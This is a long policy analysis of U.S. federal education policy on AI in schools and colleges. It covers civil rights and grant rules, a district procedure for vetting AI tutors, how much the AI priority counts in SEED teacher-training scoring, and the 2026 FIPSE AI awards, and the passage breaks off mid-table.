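AI can easily cause this kind of harm. For example, software that predicts which pupils will drop out could wrongly flag Black pupils twice as often as white pupils with similar records, even though nobody intended it, and the vendor may not know.

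On July 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Education announced that it was removing disparate impact from the regulations. It argued that the rules let demographic data alone prove a violation, which pushed schools to consider race in decisions such as discipline. Sixty civil rights and education groups objected, according to K-12 Dive. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, warned that the change came just as research was revealing unintentional harm to students from AI in schools. The National School Boards Association said that state law still applies.

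The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue under the disparate impact regulations, so the Department was the main enforcer of those regulations. The Department's Title VI regulations now apply to the dropout software only if someone can show that the district discriminated on purpose.

The Department has also withdrawn advice on the subject. Its November 2024 resource, *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 21 examples of AI use that might break civil rights law, K-12 Dive reported at the time. *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026) reports that the Department rescinded the documents on December 3, 2026, to curb what it called "federal micromanagement". *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that one of them covered AI bias. This appears to be the 2024 resource.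 Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the law, but districts have lost the Department's clearest explanation of how the law applies to AI.

### Grant rules

Federal grant regulations require costs to be necessary and reasonable for the project, so a district can't, for example, charge 5,000 chatbot licences to a grant that serves 400 pupils. The regulations also require grantees to take reasonable cybersecurity measures to protect personal information, but don't name a technical standard.

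Grantees must keep grant records for at least three years after the project's final report. The U.S. Department of Education's *Grants and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* applies this rule to AI transcripts of grant meetings. The rule could conflict with a promise to delete pupils' data quickly, so a district should keep its invoices, contracts and results separate from pupils' chats and essays wherever it can.

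According to the same page, grantees should warn everyone at a meeting, in writing and aloud, before using AI to transcribe it. If someone declines to take part, the grantee may need to hold the meeting another way. Under this advice, adults at a grant meeting get more notice and choice than parents get under the AI priority when their child spends three hours a week with a chatbot.

These regulations may change. The Department proposed major revisions to its own grant rules on August 24, 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins.

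### How much existing law covers

The table compares the commenters' requests with federal law as it stood in early December 2026.

| Request | What federal law requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent | Consent for online services that collect data from children under 13, which a school can often give | Consent for most school AI tools used by pupils aged 13 and over |
| Opt-outs | Parents' right to stop further collection of data from children under 13 | A general right to be taught without the tool |
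| Vendor disclosure | A privacy notice for services covered by COPPA | A duty on districts to vet vendors' policies and publish them |
| Bias testing | No intentional discrimination, with wider protection for disability | Any test before or during use |
| Security | Reasonable protection of personal information | A named standard, or checks on the AI model itself |

The Department's claim holds up best on security and worst on bias. It is also weak on documentation, which the Department was discussing when it made the claim. The Department cited two regulations when it refused a commenter's request for records on AI used in high-stakes decisions. One concerns publications and copyright. The Department said the other, 2 CFR 200.334, gives agencies access to records, but its own AI page cites that section as the three-year retention rule. Neither regulation requires a grantee to find out how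 often an AI grading tool is wrong, so the commenter's proposal would have added something new.

### The guidance letter of July 2025

The Department also relied on a letter it sent to grantees on July 22, 2025. The letter confirmed that schools and colleges can spend existing federal grants on AI, including formula grants, if the spending fits each programme's rules. THE Journal's *ED Offers Guidance on the Use of Federal Grants* (2025) lists three groups of permitted uses:

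- Teaching materials, including tools that adapt to pupils as they work, and training for educators and families
- Tutoring, by AI alone or alongside human tutors, and software that matches pupils with tutoring
- College and career advice, including virtual advisers and models that predict which students need more support

The letter also gives five principles, which North Dakota's *Using Federal Funds to Support AI in Education* summarises. Educators should lead the use of AI. Its use should be ethical, which includes teaching pupils to evaluate AI and use it appropriately. AI systems should be accessible to people with disabilities and comply with privacy law. Parents and others affected should be able to understand how the systems work, and the Department wants parents to take part in decisions about adopting them.

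These are sensible principles, but the letter doesn't make them conditions of a grant. It doesn't specify, for example, how many parents a district must consult or what happens if most of them object. A district could hold one poorly attended evening meeting and claim to have followed the letter. The models that predict which pupils need support are among those most likely to treat groups unequally, yet the letter doesn't require districts to test them for bias.

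### Two failures of school technology

In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to answer questions about pupils' grades, attendance and assignments. A start-up called AllHere built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. Three months later, AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district switched the chatbot off. A former AllHere engineer said the system had included pupils' personal details in requests that didn't need them and sent those requests to outside companies. Federal prosecutors later charged the company's founder with defrauding investors.

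The other case didn't involve AI, but AI tools often hold the same kinds of data. In December 2024, an intruder used a stolen password to enter a support system at PowerSchool, which stores records for thousands of school districts. The intruder copied names, addresses and, for some people, Social Security numbers and medical notes. Some of the records belonged to pupils who had left school years earlier. PowerSchool paid a ransom in return for a promise to destroy the data, but in May 2025 extortionists used the same data to make demands of school districts.

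The Los Angeles district depended on a company that ran out of money, and the engineer's account suggests that the system shared data unnecessarily. The PowerSchool breach did more damage because old records were still stored. A district can guard against all these problems before it signs a contract.

### A procedure for a district

Suppose a district wins a grant for an AI writing tutor for pupils aged 10 to 14. It could take these steps in order:

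1. **List the data.** Staff run the tool with an invented pupil's account and write down everything it collects, such as essays, time spent and voice recordings. If a later export contains anything missing from the list, this step has failed.

2. **Cut what the tool doesn't need.** A writing tutor can usually work with a code in place of a name and with voice recording turned off. Real names in the requests that the vendor sends to an outside AI company are a sign of failure.

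3. **Settle who consents.** COPPA protects the pupils who are under 13 but not their older classmates. It is simplest to give every pupil the stricter protection, and state law may require more. The district has a problem if nobody can find the consent behind a particular 11-year-old's account.

4. **Put the limits in the contract.** The vendor should use the data only for the school's purposes and should not train models on pupils' work, even with names removed. The contract should also name subcontractors and set deadlines for reporting breaches and deleting data. If the vendor can change these terms by posting new ones on its website, they offer little protection.

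5. **Test the tool on the pupils it might serve worst.** Someone who uses a screen reader should complete a full lesson. Staff can also submit the same essay under different names, or compare the tool's scores with teachers' scores for pupils who are learning English. The tool isn't ready if a blind pupil needs a classmate to operate it or if equally good essays receive different scores.

6. **Tell parents and offer an alternative.** TeachAI's *Sample Letter to Parents and Guardians on the Use of AI* is a useful starting point, but the district should add what the tool collects and how to decline. The step has failed if parents first hear about the tool from their children, or if pupils who decline have nothing useful to do.

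7. **Start small and put one person in charge.** Three classes could use the tool for a month, with a named member of staff who has the authority to turn it off. If teachers start pasting pupils' essays into their own chatbot accounts instead, the district has lost control of the data.

8. **Keep checking.** Staff read a sample of conversations each month, log complaints and repeat the tests when the vendor changes its AI model. An empty log after a whole term with hundreds of pupils probably means that nobody is looking.

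9. **Stop when necessary.** The district decides in advance what will end the project, such as a data breach, worse results on quizzes without the tool or a vendor in financial trouble. It then closes the accounts and gets written confirmation that the vendor and its subcontractors have deleted the data. If turning off the tool would also wipe out pupils' marks, the district should have kept its own copies.

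Steps 4 and 5 take the most staff time, so an applicant should include them in the grant budget. A small district could share the work with neighbouring districts.

### What states, districts and parents have done

States have set very different rules. New York already bars vendors from selling pupils' data or using it for marketing, and requires districts to publish information about their contracts. Ohio's 2025 budget law gave public school districts until July 1, 2026, to adopt a policy on AI. Grantees in states without such laws have mainly the federal minimum to follow.

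Bailey counted twelve state bills introduced in 2026 that respond to concerns about digital tools replacing teacher-led lessons. He argued that leaving states, districts and families to define terms such as "age-appropriate" would fragment the market for AI companies that build for schools.

Districts can set their own limits for young children without waiting for the state. A district could, for example, bar pupils from using chatbots directly before sixth grade. The lack of trials with younger children is a good reason for such a limit. The district could still meet the priority by training teachers or teaching about AI without screens.

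Local opposition can also end a project. In April 2026, New York City withdrew its plan for Next Generation Technology High School, which would have been the city's first public high school focused on AI, after sustained opposition from parents. The withdrawal lends some support to the Department's view that communities can decide for themselves. But a district that decides this way may lose years of planning over objections it could have dealt with earlier.

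Bailey cited the New York decision when he warned that the Department might regret "sidestepping parental consent". He thought the backlash against AI and screens in schools was still growing, and later evidence suggests he was right. In August, Gardenswartz (2026) reported in *Poll* on research that found a growing majority of American voters were concerned about AI's effect on learning.

Members of Congress have taken up some of the commenters' requests. Broadband Breakfast's *Education Department Finalizes AI Priorities* (2026) reports that senators introduced two bipartisan bills on children and AI on May 6, 2026, one of which would fund AI literacy. Another proposal, described in the Senate HELP Committee's *LIFE with AI Act*, would let parents see parts of technology contracts before schools sign them, expand FERPA's definition of student records, and require parental consent before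 anyone trains facial recognition on pupils' photos.

The most concrete progress has come from teachers' unions. In September 2026, Microsoft accepted the data rules of the American Federation of Teachers, a national union, as Sparks (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, followed on November 10. Modan (2026) reports in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* that the agreement is legally binding and applies to the company's existing contracts with school districts. Anthropic can use information about pupils and educators only for authorised educational purposes, and schools control how long it keeps the data. It must also tell schools and families what data it collects and what limitations its products have.

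This covers much of what commenters wanted from vendors, and a district could ask other companies for the same terms. But it doesn't fully address Bailey's warning, because the terms Modan describes give families information but no right to refuse. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, hopes to see the safeguards "embedded in law". Since Bailey wrote, the Department has removed rules and guidance that applied to AI in schools and has not added a consent requirement to the priority.

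## How much the priority is worth in points: the 2026 teacher-training competition

The Supporting Effective Educator Development (SEED) competition is a good case for working out how much the AI priority helps an applicant outscore its rivals, because the Department published the scoring in detail.

The Department had about $90 million for projects lasting up to three years. It expected to make 25 to 30 awards averaging $3.5 million, though $90 million pays for only 25 awards of that size. The official listing, *Supporting Effective Educator Development 84.423A* (2026), gives the expected number as 30, which would lower the average to $3 million.

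### Literacy or mathematics first

AI was optional for SEED applicants, but the U.S. Department of Education said in its application notice that it would consider only projects that addressed literacy or mathematics. Projects also had to train either teachers or school leaders, such as principals. Applicants had to cite one or two studies for each of these two requirements, but did not have to cite any for the AI part.

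A summer institute on AI for biology teachers was therefore ineligible. A college could still have included biology teachers in a project on reading and vocabulary in science lessons and added sessions on AI.

The competition was open to colleges, national nonprofit groups and the federal Bureau of Indian Education, but school districts couldn't apply on their own. Colleges and nonprofits could bring in a company as a partner.

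Only paragraph (a)(v) counted for the AI bonus, and it is about teachers' own subjects. Most principals don't teach a subject, so a SEED project that trains only principals would struggle to earn the points.

AI is also easier to work into mathematics than into early reading. A middle school maths teacher can show how a program fits a line to data and uses it to make predictions, which is close to what the class is already studying. In a reading project, older pupils could guess the next word in a sentence and compare their guesses with a language model's. But it is hard to see how a first-grade teacher would use AI in a phonics lesson.

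### Where the 120 points come from

Reviewers could award up to 100 points on the selection criteria and up to 20 more for the three competitive preference priorities.

| Part of the score | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project design | 40 |
| Management plan | 25 |
| Evaluation | 25 |
| Resources and costs | 10 |
| Endorsement by a governor or state education chief | 10 (all or nothing) |
| AI | 5 |
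| Apprenticeships for educators | 5 |
| Total | 120 |

AI accounts for at most 5 of the 120 points, or about 4 percent. The logic model, a diagram of how the project's activities should lead to its results, is worth 8.

The selection criteria consist of 13 factors, and the Department gave reviewers a suggested scale for each. An application that reviewers rate "adequate" on every factor scores between 61 and 87 points, depending on where it falls within that rating. That 26-point range is more than five times the AI bonus, so an applicant with limited time is better off improving the main plan first.

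The suggested scales don't cover the preference priorities, so reviewers had no official guide to what separates 2 points for AI from 4. Some may have used the scale for other five-point items, where 1 or 2 means "limited", 3 or 4 means "adequate" and 5 means "exceptional".

Adding AI can also lower the rest of the score. Suppose a university cuts 20 hours from its reading course to make room for AI and earns 4 of the priority's 5 points. Reviewers then lower its marks for the quality and intensity of the training from 8 to 6, for the logic model from 8 to 7 and for feasibility from 12 to 11. The 4 points lost on these criteria cancel the 4 gained for AI.

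### When 5 points decide an award

The AI bonus changes the result only for an application that would otherwise fall just short. Its other points must be below the lowest winning total, and the AI points must be enough to close the gap. In this invented example, the lowest winning total is 104:

| Application | Criteria | Endorsement | AI | Total without AI | Total with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
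| A | 97 | 10 | 4 | 107 | 111 | Wins either way |
| B | 92 | 10 | 4 | 102 | 106 | Wins because of AI |
| C | 95 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 100 | Loses either way |

Past SEED results suggest that many applications get similar scores, much as B's score is close to the cut-off. The U.S. Department of Education's SEED page lists scores between 106.3 and 110 for the twelve new projects that won in 2020. With 5 fewer points, even the top-scoring project would have fallen below the lowest winning score.

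The 2022 scores were more spread out. The first 22 winners scored between 99.33 and 110, and 12 of them would have fallen below 99.33 if they had lost 5 points. In fiscal 2023, the Department funded more applications from the same competition, including eight that had scored between 97.66 and 98.67. With 2 more points, any of those eight would have outscored the lowest of the first winners and might have received its money a year earlier.

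The Department's list leaves out the losing applications, so it doesn't show how many fell just short. The bonuses were also different in the years these figures cover. In 2026, the all-or-nothing endorsement probably split applicants into two groups about 10 points apart. If enough strong applicants had endorsements to use up the money, the AI bonus mattered mainly in choosing among them.

If every application near the cut-off gets 4 points for AI, the cut-off rises by 4 and the bonus gives none of them an advantage. An applicant that leaves AI out, however, is 4 points behind.

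Small disagreements between reviewers can also matter. Past scores such as 97.66 and 98.33 suggest that the Department averages three reviewers' marks. If two reviewers give an AI plan 5 points and the third gives it none because she thinks it belongs under a different paragraph of the priority, the average is 3.33. The applicant loses 1.67 points, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the eight projects funded later.

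Besides the ranking, the Department can consider how an applicant performed on earlier grants. By law it must spread SEED grants across urban, suburban and rural areas where practicable, and it can't give one applicant two grants in the same competition.

### Ten points for an endorsement

An endorsement is worth 10 points, twice as many as a perfect AI plan. For example, a college that scores 90 on the criteria and 4 on AI would total 94. A rival that scores 86 on the criteria and ignores AI, but has its governor's endorsement, would total 96. Full marks for AI would bring the first college only to 95. An applicant without an endorsement needs full marks for both AI and apprenticeships to earn the same 10 points.

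The U.S. Department of Education explains on its supplemental priorities page that endorsements let it encourage state-coordinated projects in programmes where states can't apply themselves. SEED is one of those programmes. This makes some sense, because states license teachers and set academic standards, and a new training course is more likely to outlast its grant if the state supports it.

An endorsement is weak evidence of a plan's quality, because the applicant receives 10 points whether the governor's office studied the plan closely or barely read it. A college whose state officials are slow, or dislike the college, loses all 10 points and can do little about it. A national nonprofit that works in several states has more officials to ask, and the Department's wording seems to require only one of them to agree.

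The endorsement bonus has also created work for state officials. Najarro and Riser-Kositsky reported in Education Week on September 11 that state leaders were facing requests for endorsement letters from grant applicants (*What 'Returning Ed. to the States' Looks Like...*, 2026). Frank (2026) writes in *Indiana Federal Programs Weekly Brief*, a consultancy's newsletter for school administrators, that the Department also gave points for endorsements in competitions for children's literacy and for performance-based pay. Frank advises applicants to ask early, because officials usually want time to review an application before they sign. SEED applicants had 46 days to design a project, write the application and get an endorsement letter.

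The competition for training teachers of English learners is the best evidence so far of how much endorsements matter. All 12 winners had submitted letters from state leaders, according to press officials cited in *After Layoffs and Cuts, Ed. Dept. Funds New English Learner Teacher Grants* (Najarro, Education Week, November 13, 2026).

All 12 winners had letters, but this doesn't prove that the letters decided the awards, because many losing applicants may have had them too. If letters made no difference to who won and half of the applicants had one, the chance that all 12 winners would have one is about 1 in 4,000. If nine in ten had one, the chance is better than 1 in 4. So either most applicants obtained letters or the bonus helped to exclude those who didn't, and we can't tell which without figures for the losing applicants. Either way, an applicant should try to get the letter before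 working for weeks on the AI part.

### The matching contribution

SEED grantees must also cover at least 25 percent of a project's total cost each year from non-federal sources, either in cash or through in-kind contributions such as staff time and rooms.

It is easy to calculate this wrongly, because the 25 percent applies to the total cost and not to the grant. A grant of $3.5 million covers 75 percent of the total, so the calculation is:

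- Total cost: $3,500,000 ÷ 0.75 = $4,666,667
- Matching contribution: $4,666,667 − $3,500,000 = $1,166,667

A college that instead calculated its contribution as 25 percent of the grant would budget $875,000, which is $291,667 too little. The correct contribution, spread evenly over three years, is about $389,000 a year. The application must include evidence of the first year's share.

The AI part adds to this bill. If it costs $150,000 over three years, the grant can pay $112,500 and the college must provide the other $37,500. The college could count toward its share some of the salary of a computer science lecturer who teaches the AI sessions, as long as federal money doesn't already pay for that time.

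### Writing an AI part that earns points

A good AI part trains teachers, stays within their subjects and supports the main project. Suppose a university plans to train 120 middle school maths teachers. It could add 20 hours on AI, spread over the school year, in these steps:

1. Teachers measure the hand spans and heights of a group of adults, plot the results and draw a line through the points by eye.
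2. They have a computer fit the line, then use it to predict the heights of 12-year-olds. The predictions are poor because the data came only from adults, which shows teachers how an AI system can go wrong when its data doesn't match the people it is used on.
3. Each teacher turns the exercise into a lesson for a class that is already studying graphs.
4. A coach watches the lesson, and the teacher revises it and teaches it again.

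The university could promise that at least 100 of the 120 teachers will teach two such lessons by May, and that it will test whether their pupils can explain why a prediction failed. The AI sessions take little away from the maths training because fitting a line to data is part of school maths.

The university should set these targets itself, since none of the Department's seven performance measures for SEED mentions AI. The measures cover things such as teachers' effectiveness and pupils' gains in literacy and maths.

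The Department's wording also points to several ways of losing the AI points:

- The applicant doesn't name the priority, which forfeits the points. It should appear in the one-page abstract, where applicants have to list the priorities they are addressing, and again under its own heading in the main narrative.
- The AI part has nothing to do with the main project. If a phonics project includes a talk on self-driving cars, reviewers have little reason to give it AI points and may mark down the logic model as well.
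- The applicant proposes a tool when the Department asked for training. A chatbot that marks essays might still earn credit on the selection criteria, where one factor worth 8 points covers efficient methods, including technology.
- The training is too short. In the notice, the Department defined professional development as sustained and intensive, and specifically excluded one-day and short-term workshops.
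- The AI part is missing from the budget and timetable. Reviewers may reasonably doubt that it will happen, and they also score whether the whole plan is feasible.

The AI part should also be easy for a non-specialist to follow. When the Department recruited reviewers for its 2026 teacher-training competitions, it asked for experience in areas such as teacher preparation, programme evaluation, literacy and numeracy, but didn't mention AI. It told reviewers to expect eight to ten applications and 35 to 40 hours of work, including training and meetings, or about four hours per application. A plain sentence such as "Teachers learn why a prediction can be wrong" will probably do better than a paragraph about model architectures.

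The AI part is probably worth the effort for a maths project, because it fits the subject and scores near the cut-off tend to be close. An applicant with a phonics project may do better to spend that time on the evaluation plan, which is worth up to 25 points.

A bonus of this size suits a programme whose main aim is better teaching of reading and maths. It is big enough to decide between two similar applications but too small to win a grant for a weak one. However, it also rewards applicants for adding a small AI component they wouldn't otherwise have planned, and reviewers have to judge from a few pages whether the applicant is serious about it.

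### The results so far

The Department planned to announce the SEED awards by September 30, 2026. It appears not to have published a list of winners by early December, so there is no public count of how many addressed AI. Because addressing AI earned bonus points but was not required, the number could be anywhere from none to all of them.

If the Department posts the winners' abstracts, as it did for the eight projects it funded in fiscal 2023, readers will be able to count how many claimed the AI priority. The points they earned for it will be harder to find, because the Department's past lists give only total scores. It did, however, also post reviewers' comments on the grants it renewed in 2021.

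## What the first federal AI grants to colleges paid for

Colleges won federal AI grants while the Department's AI priority was still a proposal. On November 12, 2025, the Department opened a competition in the Special Projects programme of the Fund for the Improvement of Postsecondary Education (FIPSE). Congress created the fund in 1972 to try out new ideas in higher education. The Department announced $169 million in awards on January 5, 2026, and about $50 million of that went to AI.

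### The two AI themes

The U.S. Department of Education's application notice, *Applications for New Awards; Fund for the Improvement of Postsecondary Education* (2025), offered money for four subjects: AI, civil discourse on campus, short job-training programmes, and changes to accreditation, the outside approval that colleges need before their students can use federal aid. AI had two absolute priorities, with about $25 million reserved for each. A college could lead only one AI application, so it had to choose between the two priorities.

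The first AI priority aimed to improve college students' results, and it had two parts. Part (a) covered teaching AI literacy, including responsible use and how to spot AI-generated false information. Part (b) covered partnerships with state or local education agencies to use AI for tutoring, advice, personalised lessons or school administration. The U.S. Department of Education said in its answers to applicants' questions that a project could address either part or both. Every project also had to assess what college students learned, even one that helped a school district tutor 12-year-olds with AI.

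The partnership condition narrowed the first priority, because the Department told colleges without a state or local agency as a partner not to attempt part (b). Without such a partner, a college that wanted an AI tutor for its own algebra students would have had to present the project as AI literacy under part (a).

Under the second priority, projects had to use AI to improve teacher preparation through at least one of seven activities. Some of these, such as putting AI into training courses for teachers, fit that purpose, but others have little to do with preparing teachers, such as adding AI courses to a college's core curriculum or offering AI and computer science credentials in rural communities. The Department let applicants define "rural" themselves and confirmed that a master's degree in computer science could count as a credential.

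### Scoring and deadlines

Both AI priorities were absolute, so a college needed an AI project to compete for the AI money, and AI earned no bonus points. Reviewers scored applications out of 100: 45 points for project design, 30 for significance, 15 for evaluation and 10 for management. Only civil discourse projects could earn extra points. In the SEED teacher-training competition a few months later, by contrast, AI was worth at most 5 points out of 120, and an applicant could win without it.

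Applicants could earn up to 15 points for an innovative project that was likely to work better than other efforts, but they did not have to cite a study to show that it would. The Department put more weight on what others could learn from the project, with 15 points for evaluation and 15 of the design points for producing information that would help other colleges copy the work.

AI awards could be up to $4 million over 48 months. Colleges did not have to contribute their own money, but they could charge only 8 percent for indirect costs such as accounting and building maintenance.

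Applicants had 21 days to apply, including Thanksgiving. The U.S. Department of Education posted its last answers to applicants' questions on December 2, the day before the deadline, according to its official listing, *Fund for the Improvement of Postsecondary Education (FIPSE)* (2025). According to its programme page, the Department planned for each reviewer to read about ten applications between December 5 and 17. It did look for reviewers who knew about AI, which it did not do for SEED.

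The Department hurried because the money expired on December 31. Inside Higher Ed's *New Accreditors, Civic Discourse Programs Win FIPSE Grants* quotes critics of the shortened review and a former official who said FIPSE competitions typically open in the spring. That autumn's government shutdown explains only part of the delay, since a spring competition would have opened months before the shutdown.

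The short window left a small college even less time than the May 2026 competitions, which gave applicants about a month to find partners, agree on a four-year budget and write up to 35 pages.

### How AI could be a priority before April 2026

The Department skipped the usual round of public comments by using section 437(d)(1) of the General Education Provisions Act, which exempts the first competition under a new or substantially revised programme authority. The revision dated from 2008, but the Department had never held a competition under the revised authority, so it counted the 2025 competition as the first.

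The exemption covers only a first competition and any later awards to its unfunded applicants. For the next competition under the same authority, the Department would need either another exemption or a priority that had been through public comment, such as the AI priority it published in April 2026.

The Education Department's notice cited the July 2025 proposal and reused much of its wording. Its definition of AI literacy is the draft version, without the "civic awareness" and ethical reasoning that the Department added in April. Its paragraph on dual enrolment repeats the draft's reference to college and industry credentials, which the Department corrected that month.

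The Department also added the rural credentials, the assessment of college students' learning and the requirement to work with a state or local agency on most uses of AI for this competition. It left out the draft's paragraphs on gifted learners and on those who have fallen behind.

The Department chose the FIPSE winners more than three months before it published its responses to public comments on the draft priority, and it used much of the draft's wording to choose them.

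### How many grants, and for what

The Department made 18 AI awards, according to Community College Daily's *New FIPSE awards to community colleges*. That number is uncertain because the same article also gives 18 as the number of community college winners across all four subjects. QuadC's *Central Georgia Technical College Wins $3.9M Federal Grant* (2026), a press release from a software company working with one of the winners, puts the AI total at $50.8 million. If both figures are right, the average AI grant was about $2.8 million, and the Department made fewer, larger awards than the 25 averaging $2 million it had expected.

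*2025 FIPSE Grants Awarded* (Santiago, 2026) reports that 72 recipients shared $169,224,056 across all four subjects. AI projects received almost exactly what the Department had planned. Accreditation projects received nearly $15 million, about twice the planned amount, while civil discourse projects received roughly $10 million less than planned. Inside Higher Ed compiled its own database of the awards after the Department briefly posted the details and then took them down.

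Eight AI grants that the winners or the press have described range from $1.84 million to $4 million. Together they account for a little under half of the AI money:

- **Statewide work:** Idaho's State Board of Education received $4 million for AI projects at the state's public colleges and universities.
- **Research on learning:** ETS (2026), a nonprofit testing organisation, received $4 million to study and develop AI support for college learning with the University of Memphis and Georgia State University.
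- **Tutoring and advising:** Central Georgia Technical College received $3.99 million, part of it for AI tutoring and chatbots.
- **AI across a whole college:** Dallas College (2026) received $3.3 million to bring AI into its classrooms, curriculum and job training. Southern West Virginia Community and Technical College received $1.84 million to add AI to programmes such as nursing and business.
- **AI literacy:** San José State University received $2.4 million for a project on students' informed use of AI, led by its colleges of social sciences and education.
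- **Teacher preparation:** Doane University in Nebraska received $2.03 million to help classroom aides become teachers.
- **Staff training and credentials:** Cochise College in Arizona received $1.87 million, mainly to train its staff and create a short AI qualification.

Most projects mix several kinds of work, so these labels are approximate. Almost all the projects that have published any detail include staff training, which makes sense because few college lecturers have taught with AI or about it.

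### Idaho's statewide grant

Idaho's project, "Accelerate Idaho", runs from January 2026 to December 2029. It was one of two projects under the first AI priority to receive the maximum award. The state board is spending the money on two tracks. One gives all eight public colleges and universities faculty fellowships, small grants for general education courses, and AI tools for students. In the other, they compete for larger awards.

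The Idaho State Board of Education (2026) announced the first seven of these awards on September 4, choosing from sixteen proposals:

| Institution | What the award pays for | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho State University | Students build, configure and audit AI tools on a system the university runs itself | $300,000 | 2 years |
| Idaho State University | AI-supported advice to keep first-generation students on track for a degree | $299,913 | 4 years |
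| College of Eastern Idaho | AI literacy in first-year writing courses, with free teaching materials | $229,247 | 2 years |
| Boise State University | Training for teaching staff across academic departments | $299,998 | 4 years |
| Boise State University | AI literacy and job preparation for students with intellectual and developmental disabilities | $299,999 | 4 years |
| University of Idaho | AI literacy in courses for future science, English and maths teachers | $299,743 | 4 years |
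| Lewis-Clark State College | Computing equipment for AI and cybersecurity courses in 16 school districts | $150,000 | 4 years |

These amounts total about $1.88 million, nearly half of the federal grant. The board at first committed only $645,197, to cover the projects' first year.

The University of Idaho project could reach the most people for its cost, because each new teacher may go on to teach hundreds of pupils. The Lewis-Clark project spreads its money most thinly. Its $150,000 comes to about $2,300 per district per year, which is enough to buy a share of a computing system but not to pay someone to teach the course.

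When the board announced the awards, it had not yet signed final agreements with the colleges, and it expected the projects to start during the 2026–27 academic year. Five of the seven projects are supposed to last four years, but one that starts in autumn 2026 will have little more than three years before the federal grant ends. Those five will have to finish early unless Idaho gets an extension.

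Idaho's delay is partly due to the state board holding its own competition. This lets the board pick projects that suit each campus, but it has to write rules, collect proposals and review them before any student benefits. The Idaho State Board of Education noted in January that it also needed the state legislature's approval to spend the money.

Neither of the board's announcements includes a numerical target, such as how many students will complete an AI unit or how many more will graduate. The Department required every applicant to propose its own measures, with a starting point and a target for each, and to report on them every year. It set no common measure for the AI grants, so Idaho could count students who finish a writing course while another grantee counts staff who attend a workshop, and both could report success. As of early December 2026, Idaho does not appear to have published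 any results for students.

### Three college projects

Central Georgia Technical College, which serves more than 30,000 people a year, will use its grant to offer AI tutoring at any hour and build chatbots that help students with college procedures, course activities and job preparation. It will also add machine learning to technician courses and let manufacturing instructors earn professional certificates in AI and robotics. The college describes these plans in *CGTC Awarded $3.9 Million Grant to Enhance Education Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

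The tutoring is the riskiest part. The college describes the platform as monitored and secure but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the tutor makes students attempt a problem before helping them. Limits of that kind seemed to reduce harm in the school trials.

QuadC, which sells student support software, is working with the college on the project. Only colleges, public agencies and nonprofit groups could apply for the grants, and the Department barred for-profit companies from applying as partners. But colleges can evidently still use such companies as suppliers, so some of the grant money reaches technology companies.

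Cochise College (2026) plans a "micro-credential" (a short qualification in one set of skills) in generative AI and a programme linking schools and local employers. Its early work has focused on its own staff. In their 2026 conference session, *From Grant to Playbook*, Ashby and Versluis presented a four-level training path for teaching staff and a separate programme for other employees.

They also planned to offer the materials free to other colleges. The Department generally requires grantees to let the public reuse materials they create with grant money, so a small college elsewhere could adopt the Cochise training without paying to develop it. This may be one of the grant's more valuable results if other colleges use the materials before they go out of date.

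Doane University's project helps paraprofessionals, or classroom aides, earn teaching credentials while they keep working. Stenka describes it in the university's announcement as a partnership with BloomBoard, an education company, and school districts. MeriTalk SLG, a news site on government technology, describes the aim as giving school educators AI skills. The project could be worthwhile even with little AI in it, since aides already know the pupils and the schools. But that makes it hard to tell how much of the $2 million pays for AI education.

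### The dispute over the money

FIPSE money usually supports several programmes. Congress names them and indicates how much each should get in a report that accompanies the annual spending law. For fiscal 2025, however, Congress passed a year-long continuing resolution, which continues funding at earlier levels, and wrote no such report. Community College Daily's *Washington Watch* explains that the administration used the lack of a report to move money within the fund.

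Earlier administrations had treated the reports as if they were law, according to *FIPSE Funding Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025), from the Association of Community College Trustees. This time there was no report to follow, so the Department's position is stronger in law than in custom. It spent the money on the fund's broad legal purpose, but not on the programmes Congress had been supporting.

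In *Q&A*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Kerr and Dimino (2026) count seven programmes that together lost nearly $170 million. One was the Postsecondary Student Success Program, which has paid for coaching, early warnings when students struggle, and efforts to bring back those who dropped out. Its 22 grants have involved more than 40 colleges in 14 states. Another was the Basic Needs programme, which helps colleges provide food, transport, childcare and mental health services.

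The National College Attainment Network, which works to get more students into and through college, argued that the loss would hurt low-income and first-generation students most. Insight Into Academia's *Colleges Weigh Opportunities and Risks as FIPSE Program Is Reshaped* quotes the network's warning that the change "discontinues several important programs".

The U.S. Department of Education argued that higher education needed to change. When it announced the competition, Under Secretary Nicholas Kent called for "bold, seismic change" to restore confidence in colleges. In announcing the awards, the Department said the new grants would support student success and prepare students for work. It also cited a "historic number of applications" as a sign that colleges wanted the change.

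The number of applications is weak evidence of colleges' priorities. The Department did not publish it in the announcement, and colleges that would have applied to the older programmes had nowhere else in FIPSE to apply that year. A college may also want $2 million for AI and still think the money would do more good if spent on childcare.

The claim about student success is more plausible. Idaho State's advising project is for first-generation students, and an AI tutor available at midnight could help a student who works during the day. But these projects don't replace what the Basic Needs programme provided. If a student is dropping out because she can't pay for childcare, better advice will help her only by leading her to some.

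The older student success programme paid colleges to expand methods that already had evidence behind them, while AI applicants did not have to cite any evidence. Supporters of the AI grants can answer that FIPSE exists to try new ideas, which have rarely been tested in trials. That is a good reason to fund some AI experiments, but it doesn't explain why the Department had to stop all new awards for the older programmes to fund them.

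The damage was smaller than the word "discontinues" suggests. Colleges that already held FIPSE grants kept them, because the fund pays for a whole project from one year's money. Two of the four programmes on the network's list, student success and centres for veteran students, held new competitions in May 2026. The new student success competition listed AI among the four subjects applicants could choose.

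## From award to final payment: how a grant can be delayed, cut or ended

A grantee that wins a competition may not receive the whole grant. The Department usually decides year by year whether to keep paying for a project, and in 2025 it ended hundreds of grants early. Courts have since ruled against several of those decisions, but the administration has proposed rules that would make grants easier to end.

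Suppose the university from the SEED example wins $3.5 million over three years to train 120 maths teachers, with 20 hours on AI. Its money depends on these decisions:

| Stage | Who decides | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Reviewers the Department recruits | Selection criteria and bonus points |
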